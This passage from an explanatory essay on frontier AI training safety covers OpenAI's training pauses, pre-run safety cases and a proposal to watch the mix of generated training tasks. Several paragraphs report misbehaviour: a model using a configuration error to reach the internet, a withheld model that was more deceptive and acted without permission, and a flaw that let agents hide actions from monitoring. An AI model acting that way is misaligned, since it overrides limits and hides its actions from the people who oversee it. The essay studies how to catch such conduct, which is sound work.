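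In August, OpenAI also paused training for two weeks on models it intended to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it studied smaller ones. This is a practical use of extrapolation from compute. With an adaptive generator, though, the smaller runs might predict the larger one poorly, because a weaker agent would get easier tasks and might never reach the ones that exercise a risky skill. OpenAI has not said whether its environments adapt in this way.

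In September, OpenAI proposed that developers write a safety case before each frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review the safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. Developers would also be able to trace everywhere a misaligned model had produced data or graded answers, so that they could undo the effects. Tracing would be particularly useful if the misaligned model had been writing training environments.

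The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants people and AI agents to check training data, and tamper-proof records of what agents do. The proposal covers only reinforcement learning, and OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". A safety case written before a training run can describe the generator and its first tasks, but the tasks may change during the run. For the safety case to remain valid, it would have to set limits on the mix of tasks, such as a maximum share that train a risky skill, and require a new review if the generator exceeded them.

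The same month, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, with internet access blocked. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and was asking for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

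OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which the company's head of safety systems said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to go ahead without permission. OpenAI hopes to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning, which suggests it thinks later training can change this behavior. A newer model can therefore be worse in ways that a trend in ability would not predict.

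OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* goes further and proposes industry-wide thresholds based on perplexity and other evaluations. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Pachocki acknowledged that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. It also reports that Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks, which Anthropic says is unrelated to any incident.

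Perplexity would be a poor way to detect capabilities gained through self-generated training in particular. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress between the two therefore came after pretraining, which is when models practise in environments. The other evaluations in OpenAI's proposal would have to detect whatever a model had learned from generated environments.

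### Watching what the generator produces

Monitoring the tasks the generator produces could give an earlier warning. An agent has to practise on tasks before it can learn from them, so a change in the mix of tasks should be visible before it has had its full effect. Suppose that, in the earlier example, risky tasks made up 1 per cent of episodes in the first half of the run and 39 per cent in the second. At the halfway point, the agent would have practised the skill 50,000 times, and a test might find little wrong. Another 1.95 million episodes would still lie ahead, and someone who checked the mix every day could stop most of them.

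A small daily sample can be enough for this check. A developer could draw 1,000 episodes at random each day, have a language model label the skills in each, and raise an alarm if 20 or more involved the risky skill. If the true share were 1 per cent, there would be a false alarm about once in 300 days. If the share had risen to 3 per cent, a single day's sample would trigger the alarm about 98 per cent of the time.

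Those figures assume perfect labels. If the labelling model caught 90 per cent of risky episodes but mislabelled 2 per cent of ordinary ones as risky, it would flag about 29 episodes a day when 1 per cent were truly risky and 46 when 3 per cent were. The developer would have to measure the usual number of flags first and set the alarm above it. A gradual increase would be hard to notice among the errors, but a jump to 20 per cent would still be obvious.

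An alarm could also determine when to test the agent. Developers could run their dangerous-capability tests after every 50,000 episodes that exercise the skill, instead of at fixed dates or amounts of compute. In the example, they would run two rounds of tests under the expected mix and 40 under the generator's mix.

How much an agent practices a task is only a rough guide to what it learns, however. An agent that fails every risky task may learn little from a million of them, so the monitor should record success rates too. The monitor can also miss an ability that emerges from a combination of ordinary skills, or one that nobody has thought to label. A growing number of episodes that fit no category would at least be worth investigating. If a world model generates the environments, the monitor would have to interpret video.

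The records must also be out of the agent's reach. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. In a system like SPADE, where the same model writes the tasks and attempts them, a monitor should examine the programs and what they do when run, not just the model's descriptions of them.

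Parts of such a system already exist. Liu and colleagues tracked the subjects, difficulty and diversity of SPADE's environments. In the version without outside documents, a diversity monitor could have detected the decline as it happened, but not beforehand. Anthropic goes further in one respect by automatically reviewing all its environments for exploitable rewards and broken tasks, both before and during training runs. Recording which skills each environment exercises would be a natural addition, but neither project tested whether a shift in those skills gives advance warning of a dangerous ability.
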